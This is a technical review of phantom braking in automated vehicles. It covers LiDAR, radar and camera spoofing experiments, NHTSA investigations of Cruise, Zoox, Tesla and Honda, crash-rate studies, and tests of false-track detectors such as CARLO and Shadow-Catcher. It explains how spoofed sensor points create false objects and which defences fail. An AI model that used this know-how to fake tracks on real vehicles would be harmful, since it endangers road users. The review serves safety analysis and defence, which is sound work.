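| Test | What moved | Where the test ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021 | Nothing, or only the target car | Raw points |
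| Sato and colleagues, 2023 | Nothing | Raw points; detectors tested with modelled points |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Car with a human driver, 60 km/h | Raw points for the false wall |
| Sato and colleagues, 2025 | Software-driven vehicle, up to 15 km/h | Vehicle stopped |
| Lou and colleagues, 2024 | Car with recording sensors, 5 or 10 km/h | Planned braking, calculated later |
| Yahia and colleagues, 2025 | Software-driven car, 8 km/h | Vehicle stopped |

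In both tests that went as far as braking, the false object was stationary, so the closing speed was the vehicle's own speed and the tracker didn't have to infer any motion from false readings. None of the six tests reproduced the false track at the intersection, where a nonexistent car approaches at increasing speed. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (Xu et al., 2022) listed LiDAR attacks that create or alter a trajectory among those that still needed validation. Researchers have demonstrated two parts of such an attack separately on the VLP-16, moving false points smoothly and forming them into the shape of a car, but only with the sensor at rest.

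### Errors in the vehicle's own position

The Japanese laboratory behind the false wall has more recently targeted the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many automated vehicles estimate their position by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier scans or a map. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false points to disrupt such an estimate in a real environment full of buildings and other features. Earlier attacks had worked mainly in places with few features, where the software has little to match. The test ended with a wrong position estimate. The main danger of such an error is that the vehicle leaves its lane, and the researchers cite an analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres is enough for this on an ordinary road.

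If the tracker works in road coordinates and the vehicle's estimated position drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, every parked car appears to move sideways at that speed. The planner might brake for one of them. However, if all the parked cars on a street appear to start moving in the same direction at once, that is a strong sign that the vehicle has misjudged its own motion.

Electromagnetic interference, like light, can disturb a LiDAR. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) examines its effect on the sensor's internal electronics and reports that it can cause malfunctions despite the usual testing for electromagnetic compatibility. Malfunctions alone do not show whether such interference can keep an object consistent over several scans, which is what matters for false tracks.

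### Radar and projected images

Radar deserves separate attention because it measures closing speed directly. An object that approaches at speed v shifts the frequency of the reflected wave by

f = 2v/λ

where λ is the wavelength. For a typical car radar at 77 gigahertz, λ is 3.9 millimetres, so a closing speed of 10 metres per second shifts the frequency by about 5.1 kilohertz. A LiDAR tracker needs several positions to estimate the same speed.

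Radar can help a vehicle detect false tracks, but it can also introduce them. A false car made of LiDAR points returns no radar echo, so a vehicle that compares the two sensors has reason to doubt that the car is real. A false radar signal with the wrong frequency could give a track a dangerous closing speed in one reading, without the gradual drift that a LiDAR attack needs. A vehicle can also check radar's speed readings against its distance readings. If the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the distance should shrink by 2 metres in the next 0.2 seconds. A convincing false object would have to keep its speed and distance consistent over several readings.

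Sato, Suzuki and colleagues cite studies from 2016 and 2019 as evidence that radar is also vulnerable. The 2019 study concerned false distances. A false distance alone makes a track jump, and a gate can reject a large jump. To judge the risk of needless braking, researchers would need to falsify distance and closing speed together on a moving vehicle and let its software respond.

Cameras can be deceived more simply, by projecting an image. In 2020, Nassi and colleagues showed that this could make production driver-assistance systems react. The result is historically important because customers could buy these systems, whereas the other vehicles in this section were research platforms. However, a LiDAR measures the distance to the surface behind the image, and a radar gets no echo from a projected person or car. The finding therefore applies mainly to systems that let a camera alone trigger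 braking, and manufacturers have changed their hardware and software since then.

### Malicious use on public roads

These experiments cannot show whether anyone has used such methods maliciously on a public road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of an automated driving service, and they see no major technical obstacle to doing this on public roads, although their equipment is expensive. They note that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated vehicles.

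An attack might be hard to recognise afterwards. Mirrors and cardboard can remain at the scene, but an infrared laser is invisible to people and leaves nothing behind. A log of only the final object list would show a car or a wall, followed by braking, and a reflection from a window could produce the same entries. An investigator would need the raw sensor data from the seconds before the stop to tell an attack from a reflection.

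## Records of unnecessary braking on public roads

The cases in this section come from US investigations of robotaxis and ordinary cars that braked without good reason, and from crash reports that operators of automated vehicles have had to file with NHTSA since 2021. No attacker is known to have caused any of the braking. Unlike the experiments, these cases involved people driving or riding behind the braking vehicle. The public documents give few details of what the software was tracking, so they are better evidence of the effects of false predictions than of their causes.

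### The gap that the vehicle behind needs

Suppose a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) brakes to a stop for no reason, slowing at 8 metres per second squared. The driver behind is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The following-distance formula used earlier gives a minimum time gap of 1.8 seconds, or 27 metres.

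If the vehicle in front brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the same formula gives about 4 metres, which is too little. The follower now brakes harder than the leader, so the two are closest while both are still moving. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by ½·3·1.5², or 3.4 metres, and the follower ends up 4.5 metres per second faster than the leader. Matching the leader's speed takes another 1.5 seconds and another 3.4 metres, so the follower needs about 7 metres in all. With a leader braking at a, a follower braking at b and a reaction time t, the general formula is

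a·b·t²/(2·(b − a))

It applies if the follower reaches the leader's speed before the leader stops. The table shows the gap needed at 15 metres per second for three reaction times.

| Braking of the vehicle in front | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 3 m | 7 m | 12 m |
| 5 m/s² | 11 m | 19 m | 26 m |
| 8 m/s² | 20 m | 27 m | 35 m |

A driver following two seconds behind has a gap of 30 metres, which is enough to avoid a collision in every case but one. A driver one second behind has 15 metres, which is more than enough if the vehicle in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If it brakes at 8, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits it at about 12 metres per second (44 km/h).

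### Cruise and the road user close behind

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco and several other cities until October 2023. NHTSA began investigating the company in December 2022 after three rear-end collisions. In each, a Cruise car had braked hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind.

NHTSA's summary closing the case, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), lists 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed. Four of the crashes caused injuries, and all four involved a vulnerable road user, a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

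The 7,632 events include every event above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The rate of one crash per 763 events is therefore not the crash risk of phantom braking. If only a tenth of the events were phantom braking and all ten crashes followed those, the risk would be one in 76.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of a road user close behind, the sensors could lose precision because that road user was so near, or the software could react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the road user behind. Poor sensor precision could create a false track by misjudging a real cyclist's motion, but the software can make a wrong prediction even from a correct track. Neither document breaks down the crashes by cause.

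Braking is a poor response to a vehicle approaching from behind, because it can cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 10 metres per second and a motorcycle 10 metres behind it is travelling at 15. If neither changes speed, they collide in 2.0 seconds. The rider can prevent this by slowing at 1.25 metres per second squared or by steering past. If the robotaxi brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the time-to-impact falls to 1.2 seconds, and the rider would have to brake about as hard, with no time to react.

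Cruise argued that a recall was unnecessary. In February 2024, it presented data to NHTSA and said that its cars braked unexpectedly very rarely, at a rate "much lower than a human driver". It also argued that software updates had already reduced the problem. NHTSA asked for a recall in July. Cruise agreed in order to end the investigation, but said it did not accept the agency's conclusion. It identified eight possibly related collisions rather than ten.

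Cruise may be right about the rate, but its recall report doesn't include the data or define unexpected braking by a human driver. NHTSA also collected information from five other operators of automated vehicles, whose figures would have been a more natural comparison, but its closing summary omits them. Even software that brakes needlessly less often than people do can have a fault that endangers cyclists in one particular situation.

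The recall covered the software of 1,194 cars, all owned by Cruise or General Motors. It had little effect on the road because Cruise had already replaced the affected versions by May 2024.

### Zoox and two motorcyclists

In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days. Zoox, a California robotaxi company, described both crashes in its recall filing. In Las Vegas, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

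Only the San Francisco crash involved a false prediction about the vehicle behind. In Las Vegas, the software reacted too strongly to a real cyclist. According to Claims Journal (2025), Zoox linked this overreaction to cyclists in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the vehicle's traffic light had just turned green.

Zoox does not explain why its software predicted a collision in San Francisco, but such an error can occur even when the track is correct. Suppose a motorcycle is 8 metres behind the car and 1.5 metres to the left of its centre line, closing at 6 metres per second and moving right at 1.5 metres per second. If the software extends this motion in a straight line, it predicts that the motorcycle will hit the rear bumper after 1.3 seconds, half a metre to the right of the centre line. But a rider who means to pass on the right will keep moving right to clear the car. The software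 might instead predict that the rider will pass and cut in ahead, and braking would be reasonable if that prediction were right.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by Zoox vehicles. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles, stating that it "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard".

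Like Cruise, Zoox had argued that there was no defect. It considered the likely harm small and the situations rare. It reported no further cases of either problem after 28 April 2024, and none on its driverless vehicles at any time. It had introduced temporary measures the day after each crash and finished updating its fleet in November 2024, four months before the recall. The lack of further cases is encouraging, but with only 258 vehicles and no published mileage, it is hard to estimate how many there would have been without the fix.

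### Tesla's slowdowns on fast roads

The Tesla investigation involved far more reports than the other cases, but no known crash. It covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers reported that their cars slowed suddenly in an empty lane while adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver assistance systems was on. NHTSA had about 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, when it closed the case in June 2026.

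According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a car traveling at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. The agency treated the problem as separate from automatic emergency braking, which comes with visible and audible warnings.

A slowdown of 15 mph (6.7 metres per second) over two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. Occupants would certainly notice it, but the danger to a car behind depends mainly on how much speed the Tesla loses. If the follower slows in exactly the same way, only later, the gap shrinks by the lost speed multiplied by the delay. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is

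6.7·1.5 = 10 metres

At 65 mph, a driver one second behind starts with a gap of 29 metres and keeps 19 metres. Even with a delay of three seconds, 9 metres would remain. A driver who started within 10 metres would risk a collision, but that means following only a third of a second behind.

This is consistent with NHTSA's reasoning. The agency concluded that the slowdowns did not shorten the gap to the following vehicle enough to cause a collision, and it closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing an investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

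The reports are not a random sample of such slowdowns. If they were, zero crashes in 25,900 would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in about 8,600 leads to a crash. However, drivers have more reason to complain after a crash, so selective reporting probably doesn't explain the absence of crashes.

Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road, which suggests that the cameras may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Shadows return no radar echo, so radar data could have helped the system avoid this error. But the timing is weak evidence that the switch caused the unnecessary braking, and NHTSA did not identify a cause.

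### Honda's emergency braking

In the Honda cases, by contrast, the braking came from AEB, which the company calls the Collision Mitigation Braking System. Drivers reported that it activated when nothing was in their way. NHTSA has two investigations, both at the engineering analysis stage, which according to Newsday is the last step before the agency can seek a recall.

The larger investigation covers nearly three million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. When NHTSA upgraded it in April 2024, the agency had received 1,294 consumer complaints, 31 alleging a crash and 50 alleging an injury. Adding Honda's reports and removing duplicates brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents.

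NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes the other investigation, which covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport cars. By January 2025 there were 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. The document's text mentions two reports that alleged an injury, but its table lists three injury incidents and eight injuries.

These are all allegations. Honda responded that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many drivers complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. If the braking depends on a brief sensor error in a particular place, a dealer is unlikely to reproduce it in a workshop or on a short test drive, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that the braking didn't happen.

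In its July 2024 letter to Honda, *Information Request ID EA24002-01*, NHTSA asked how the system identifies and responds to "false target tracks". It also asked about radio interference from other cars' radars, the system's maximum deceleration and the longest time it can brake. By then, reports for the CR-V and Accord had risen to 1,397.

Another question in the letter was whether a driver has to release the accelerator completely before pressing it to override the brakes. At a steady speed, most drivers already have a foot on that pedal. If they must lift it first, they lose part of a second while the car behind is closing in.

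As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor a closing decision in either case, so both appear to be open. *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, an article on a consumer website, reported a verdict for Honda in a civil trial over the system in 2017–2019 CR-V and 2018–2020 Accord cars. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reported that the federal jury had rejected the contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law, so the trial left the dispute partly unresolved.

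Varona (2026), in *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told*, summarised the defence's argument that a collision avoidance system can make mistakes and still meet industry standards. The argument is fair, since any system that never brakes needlessly will miss some real hazards. However, neither the argument nor the jury's answer on the contract claims establishes how many mistakes are acceptable.

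### Why similar errors had different outcomes

| Investigation | What NHTSA counted | Crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 7,632 hard-braking events, justified or not | 10 | Recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox | Collisions after hard braking | 4 | Recall, March 2025 |
| Tesla | About 25,900 reports of slowdowns | None identified | Closed without a recall, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 1,294 consumer complaints, plus Honda's reports | 47 alleged | Apparently open |
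| Honda Insight and Passport | 475 reports | 3 alleged | Apparently open |

The vehicles differed in how much speed they lost. If a vehicle brakes to a full stop from 15 metres per second and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 22.5 metres, more than twice as much as behind a typical Tesla. Larger speed losses could also explain part of the difference in alleged crashes between Honda and Tesla, because AEB is designed to brake hard. Among complaints made directly to NHTSA, 31 of 1,294 about the Honda CR-V and Accord alleged a crash, as did three of 106 about the Insight and Passport, or between 2 and 3% in both groups. At the lower share, Tesla's 1,182 complaints to the agency would have included about 28 alleged crashes, but they included none.

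The comparison is imperfect because the Honda figures are allegations from the start of an engineering analysis, while the Tesla figure comes from the end of a four-year investigation. NHTSA may conclude that needless braking did not cause some of the Honda crashes, but the difference would disappear only if it dismissed nearly all of them.

The road user behind mattered most in the robotaxi cases. A motorcyclist who is about to overtake is often closer and faster than a car in the same lane. In the earlier example, where the leader brakes from 15 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared, the required gap grows from 27 to 40 metres if the follower approaches at 18 metres per second. Even if the leader brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, this faster follower needs 17 metres instead of 7. A rider passing between lanes may have less than 10 metres, and can be badly hurt in a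 collision that would only dent a car.

Having a driver who can override the braking is the most obvious difference between a Tesla and a robotaxi, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because safety drivers were on board in the three crashes that led to the Cruise investigation and in both of Zoox's motorcycle crashes. They may have had too little time to intervene. A vehicle that brakes at 8 metres per second squared loses 12 metres per second in the 1.5 seconds that a person might need to recognise the mistake and press the accelerator. A Tesla braking at 3.4 metres per second squared loses about 5 metres per second before its driver can intervene. A safety driver also has to decide whether the software has noticed a real danger that they have missed.

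Making software slower to brake is not an easy remedy. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for Zoox's next recall describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could leave its vehicles unable to avoid a car emerging from a driveway. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

### Why reports do not give a rate

Complaints alone cannot show how often a vehicle brakes needlessly per mile, because they give neither the total number of times it brakes needlessly nor the miles driven with the system on. Most drivers who experience a brief slowdown never report it, and those who do may be responding to the news. Complaints to NHTSA about Tesla rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. The agency noted that complaints coincided with a recall, media reports and the opening of its own investigation.

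The estimated rate of unnecessary braking depends heavily on how much drivers used the system and how often they reported slowdowns. As a rough calculation, if each of the 695,000 Teslas drove 12,000 miles a year for four years, they covered 33 billion miles in total, and drivers filed about 0.8 reports per million miles. But if drivers had the system on for a fifth of those miles and reported one slowdown in a hundred, the actual rate would be about 390 slowdowns per million miles with the system on, 500 times as high. The public record doesn't contain enough information to determine which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

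The later decline is just as hard to interpret. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking, and they may well have worked. Drivers may also have sold their cars, stopped using the feature or got used to the slowdowns.

Crash reports are more complete, because robotaxi operators are legally required to file them, but calculating crash rates also requires mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurers' institute IIHS, gives crash rates only for Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, because the others publish little or no mileage. The ten crashes at Cruise and four at Zoox therefore do not show which company's software braked needlessly more often. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage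 in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Braking can injure people without a collision, and crash counts omit those injuries. Richman (2026) reported in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had hurt test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles, some of whom needed months off work. Some of those stops may have been justified, but justified stops can also injure people, and passengers face the same forces.

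### How often other drivers hit robotaxis from behind

If robotaxis often braked needlessly, other drivers would probably run into them more often than into human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues compared crashes involving the two kinds of car from 2021 to 2024, using about 50 million miles that Waymo vehicles drove without a human driver. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police and left out freeways.

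| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Other drivers hit Waymo vehicles from behind in 13 crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance, but a rate far above the human one is unlikely. This is the best evidence that needless braking does not cause many rear-end crashes in at least one robotaxi fleet.

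Needless braking could still have caused a few of the 13 crashes. A fleet that is otherwise easy to follow could be hit less often overall and still cause some crashes by braking unnecessarily. The roads also differed, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Results also vary by place. An analysis of Waymo's crashes up to January 2025, reported by ScienceBlog, found a slight increase in being hit from behind in Phoenix.

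The table excludes the kind of crash that led to the Zoox recall, because Teoh and colleagues put every crash with a motorcyclist or cyclist into a separate category, even if the rider ran into the back of the automated vehicle. Waymo had one crash with a motorcyclist and three with cyclists in that category, too few for a reliable comparison with human drivers. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

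The same researchers also judged who contributed most to each crash, this time covering all operators, with or without a safety driver. Of 53 front-to-rear crashes, the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle in three but was the likely or possible main contributor in seven. In at least four of those seven, the other vehicle ran into it. Sudden braking is one plausible reason, but the published table gives no causes.

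*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require mileage data, so it covers every operator. It includes 2,450 incidents up to August 2026 but compares only those from 2021 to 2024 with human crashes, because the national data on human drivers end in 2024. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles hit the other vehicle 0.12 times for every time they were hit, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

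A low ratio can mean that robotaxis rarely hit others, that others often hit them, or both. Waymo's 2 and 13 crashes in the IIHS study give a similar ratio of 0.15, which would be the same if both numbers were ten times as high. Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could distort his result. He checked for this by comparing how often vehicles were stationary when hit. Automated vehicles were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes and human-driven ones in 65%, from which he concludes that the data do not show such a distortion.

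This check is not very convincing, because a vehicle that brakes suddenly can be hit before it has stopped. A larger share of the automated vehicles than of the human-driven ones was still moving when hit. That difference may have nothing to do with braking, but it is not evidence against sudden braking as a cause.

Both studies also depend on descriptions written by the operators. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from these descriptions and compared its answers with the recorded contact points. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact points showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other. He attributes this to the way operators describe events, and used the contact points for the rear-end result instead. The records have no equivalent field for needless braking, so a researcher has to trust the operator's account of why the vehicle slowed.

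Many rear-end crashes have nothing to do with needless braking. In the simulation study *AETHER* (2026), only 6% of the collisions that were not the automated vehicle's fault followed hard braking. A September 2026 report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta that was stopped at a red light when a car moved into its lane and hit it. A passenger reported a moderate injury.

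A crash in Las Vegas two months earlier is harder to classify. According to Waymo's report, in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*, a Waymo vehicle was slowing for a stop sign with its turn signal on when an SUV hit its right rear corner and then a utility pole. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The stop sign justified slowing, but the report does not give the deceleration, so we can't tell whether the Waymo vehicle braked harder than necessary.

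## Tests of methods for detecting false tracks

A false track usually contradicts another of the vehicle's measurements. Laser beams may return from the road behind a supposed car, or the camera may show an empty lane where the LiDAR data contain a vehicle. Unlike a gate, detection methods check for such contradictions. A method that rejected every object would detect all the false ones, so a detection rate means little without the rate of wrongly rejected real objects.

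### Laser beams that pass through a car

A real car blocks the LiDAR's beams, so few points should appear behind it. A sparse cluster of false points blocks very little, and many beams return from the road or buildings behind the supposed car. CARLO, a method from 2020, measures how much of a detected box the beams cross and what share of the points in that direction lie behind the box. If too many beams pass through, CARLO rejects the object.

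Hau, Demetriou and colleagues report in *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) that attacks with false cars close ahead succeeded in 5.5% of cases when CARLO was in place. In CARLO's original test, at least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were false, and the few real cars among them were at least 40 metres away. This percentage depends on how common false cars are, and the test data contained far more of them than any road does, so it does not give the share of real cars that CARLO rejects.

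Hau and colleagues' own method, also called Shadow-Catcher, examines only the region behind an object, which they call its 3D shadow. Simple geometry gives the length of the shadow on the road:

l = d·h/(H − h)

where d is the distance from the LiDAR to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and the far side of a 1.5-metre-high car is 10 metres away, the shadow is 30 metres long. In 120 recorded street scenes, the researchers could identify a shadow for 597 of 607 real objects.

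Shadows are rarely completely empty, so Shadow-Catcher weights each point inside them. Points near the middle of the shadow or close to the object get the most weight, because a slightly misplaced outline cannot explain them. The best version used only points within 20 centimetres of the road surface, which excludes branches and signs.

In the main test, the researchers put false cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in 600 altered scans from KITTI. Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones. The wrong flags typically occurred when a larger object stood behind the real one and its points reached into the real one's shadow. Hau and colleagues consider this less serious because the software still accepts the larger object. However, the error is still serious if a pedestrian is standing in front of a parked lorry, because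 a vehicle that stops just short of the lorry will already have hit the pedestrian.

The researchers limit their claim to objects within 10 metres. A LiDAR in its usual mode records one return per beam, so each false point also removes a real point behind it. A 2 by 2 metre patch of road returns about 860 points when it is 5 to 10 metres away, many more than the 200 the researchers assumed an attacker could add. At 15 to 20 metres the patch returns only about 196, so 200 false points could leave a shadow as empty as a real object's.

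That assumption is outdated for some sensors. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on LiDAR, describes attackers who can add thousands of points per scan, and researchers have done this in the laboratory with the older VLP-16. Hau and colleagues accept that no defence would be viable if an attacker could match the LiDAR's point density. Shadow checks are therefore least reliable on the sensors that attackers can control best.

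### Ten scans a second

A wrong-rejection rate of 6.9% produces many errors because the vehicle repeats the check for every object in every scan. At ten scans a second with five real objects in view, it makes 50 checks a second, or 180,000 an hour. About 12,400 of these, more than three a second, would wrongly reject a real object. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 180 wrong rejections an hour.

The errors are not independent, because a pedestrian may wait in front of a lorry for several seconds and the software would flag the same person repeatedly. Acting only after three flags in a row would therefore leave more of the 12,400 errors than the 60 or so expected if they were independent.

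If attacks are rare, almost all flags are wrong. Suppose an attacker creates a false object for two seconds once in 1,000 hours of driving. Shadow-Catcher would flag it in about 19 of 20 scans, but over the same 1,000 hours it would also flag real objects about 12 million times. A second stage, meant to distinguish false objects from real ones that have stray points in their shadows, was right in about 96% of cases. It would remove many of the wrong flags, but they would still far outnumber the correct ones. A vehicle could use a flag as a reason to look for other evidence, but it could not safely delete an object because of a single flag.

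### False objects in line with a real car

Hallyburton and colleagues retested these checks with false objects in line with a real car, so that the LiDAR data agreed with the camera image. They found no public code for the checks and had to rebuild them. They then tried nearly 25,000 variants per check and counted how many of the false objects that had fooled a detector still fooled it.

With CARLO, between 92% and 100% of the false objects survived, depending on the detector. With SVF, a related defence that retrains the detector to use the scene as viewed from the LiDAR's position, 90% survived. The false objects were all behind a real car, which blocks most of the beams that could have passed through them. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well these defences work against a false object between the vehicle and the car ahead, like the one that made Apollo brake in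 the simulator.

CARLO also has trouble with isolated false objects that are far away. The rebuilt version worked about as well as the original on objects close ahead, but made almost no difference at 30 metres, because few beams reach a box at that distance and hardly any pass through it. A false car that starts 40 metres away and closes at 15 metres per second comes within 10 metres after two seconds. By then its track is well established and the predicted impact is 0.7 seconds away. If close false objects are the hardest to create, as Zhang and colleagues believe, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher work best against the least feasible attacks.

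The results for Shadow-Catcher were worse still:

| Detector | False objects rejected | Real objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 19% | 70% |
| Frustum-PointNet | 42% | 97% |
| AVOD | 15% | 73% |
| EPNet | 10% | 64% |
| PointPillars | 9% | 68% |

With every detector in the table, Shadow-Catcher rejected real objects more often than false ones. Rejecting objects at random would have worked better.

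The position of the false objects may explain part of this. A false object behind a real car lies in the real car's shadow, so the space behind the false object is already empty and the object passes the check. The false object's points also fill the real car's shadow, which makes the real car look false. This would not affect other cars in the scan. Hallyburton and colleagues give a more general reason. A detector's boxes are less accurate than the true outlines Hau and colleagues used, and an inaccurate box leads to an inaccurate shadow.

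The two groups' results differ so much partly because they tested different things. Hallyburton and colleagues object that the original test used true outlines, which no vehicle has, and that Hau and colleagues tuned the method on the same data they tested it on. The original paper confirms both points. But every false object in the re-test was further away than a real car, so most were probably outside the 10 metres for which Hau and colleagues claimed success. The rebuilt version may also differ from the original in ways that affect the results. Still, Hallyburton and colleagues also tried isolated false objects close ahead, the case for which Hau and colleagues designed the method, and again found it much weaker than reported. The 94% is best read as what Shadow-Catcher could achieve with a perfect detector.

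Hallyburton and colleagues argue that LIFE, a defence that compares LiDAR data with images from stereo cameras, would miss these false objects because of its design. One of its checks compares outlines in the image, where the false object and the real car coincide. Another looks for LiDAR points that match features in the image, and the real car still supplies those. LIFE's developers had reported that it often failed when false points were behind or very near a real object. The argument is convincing, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not test LIFE, so they have no detection rate to report.

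### Implausible motion and starting points

A track can also be suspicious because of how it moves. The false car at the intersection accelerated about as hard as a sports car, but an acceleration check needs around ten readings to be reliable. Higgins, Jha and Wallom (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a limit on how much a distance may change between readings with a comparison of neighbouring sensors. Suppose two sensors are 1 metre apart and the second is directly opposite an object. If the first measures 10.05 metres, the second should measure

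√(10.05² − 1²) = 10.0 metres

A large difference means that at least one sensor is wrong.

The researchers simulated three stationary sensors about 10 metres from an object and set an alarm limit of 0.27 metres on the combined differences. They put the false-alarm rate at about 5%, which at ten readings a second would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. Their false object appeared 0.1 metres from the sensor, an error of almost 10 metres, so nearly any limit would have caught it. They give no detection rate. A slowly growing error, like those that pass a gate, would be a much harder test.

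Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that limits on motion are difficult to set. A strict limit might stop the vehicle from braking for a real hazard, and harmless events, such as a leaf covering a sensor, also cause sudden changes.

Software could also limit where a track may begin. A moving car normally comes into view at the edge of the sensors' range or from behind something, so a track that begins in the middle of an open road 20 metres ahead is suspect. Hallyburton and colleagues mention that a tracker with a map can flag objects that don't fit the road or move implausibly, but they did not test one. A limit on where tracks begin would not have caught their false car at the intersection, because it started behind a real car, where another car could well emerge. The limit could also reject a real car that the detector missed at first, for example in heavy rain.

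### Separate scores for camera and LiDAR

Many trackers that combine sensors give each track a score, the logarithm of the probability that the object is real divided by the probability that it is not. A score of L corresponds to a probability of

e^L/(1 + e^L)

that the object is real. A detection that fits the track raises the score. If a sensor that normally detects objects with probability D misses this one, the score changes by log(1 − D), which is negative.

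A tracker can accept a false car that only one sensor detects. Suppose the camera normally detects 90% of cars, so that each miss lowers a track's score by 2.3 points, and each matching LiDAR detection raises it by 3. If a false car appears only in the LiDAR data, its score rises by 0.7 at every reading. After five readings, the score has risen from 0 to 3.5, and the tracker calculates a 97% probability that the car is real, although the camera has never detected it.

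In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton and colleagues also keep a separate score for each sensor. In this example, the LiDAR score would be 15 and the camera score −11.5. If the scores differ by more than a set limit, the software marks the track as invalid.

This works much less well when the false object is in line with a real car, because the camera detects a car in that direction. The researchers therefore built a second design, which tracks objects separately for each sensor and compares the finished tracks in three dimensions. A neural network estimates distances from the camera image, which is possible partly because most cars are similar in size. A car 1.8 metres wide that fills 3° of the image is about 34 metres away. If its real width differs by 10%, the estimate is off by about 3.4 metres, which is too little to explain a LiDAR track at 20 metres.

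The table shows the results on 36 KITTI scenes. In the first three columns of figures, the attacker moved a real car's LiDAR points along the line of sight, and in the last, the attacker removed a real object from the LiDAR data. The figures for false and missed tracks are average increases per scan over the same software without an attack. A scene counts as unsafe if the software detected danger more often than it did without the attack.

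| Design | False tracks | Scenes wrongly judged unsafe | Missed tracks | Missed tracks after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 0.64 | 65% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary camera-LiDAR tracker | 0.84 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Same tracker with separate scores | 0.39 | 35% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Separate tracks, combined later | −0.01 | 0% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

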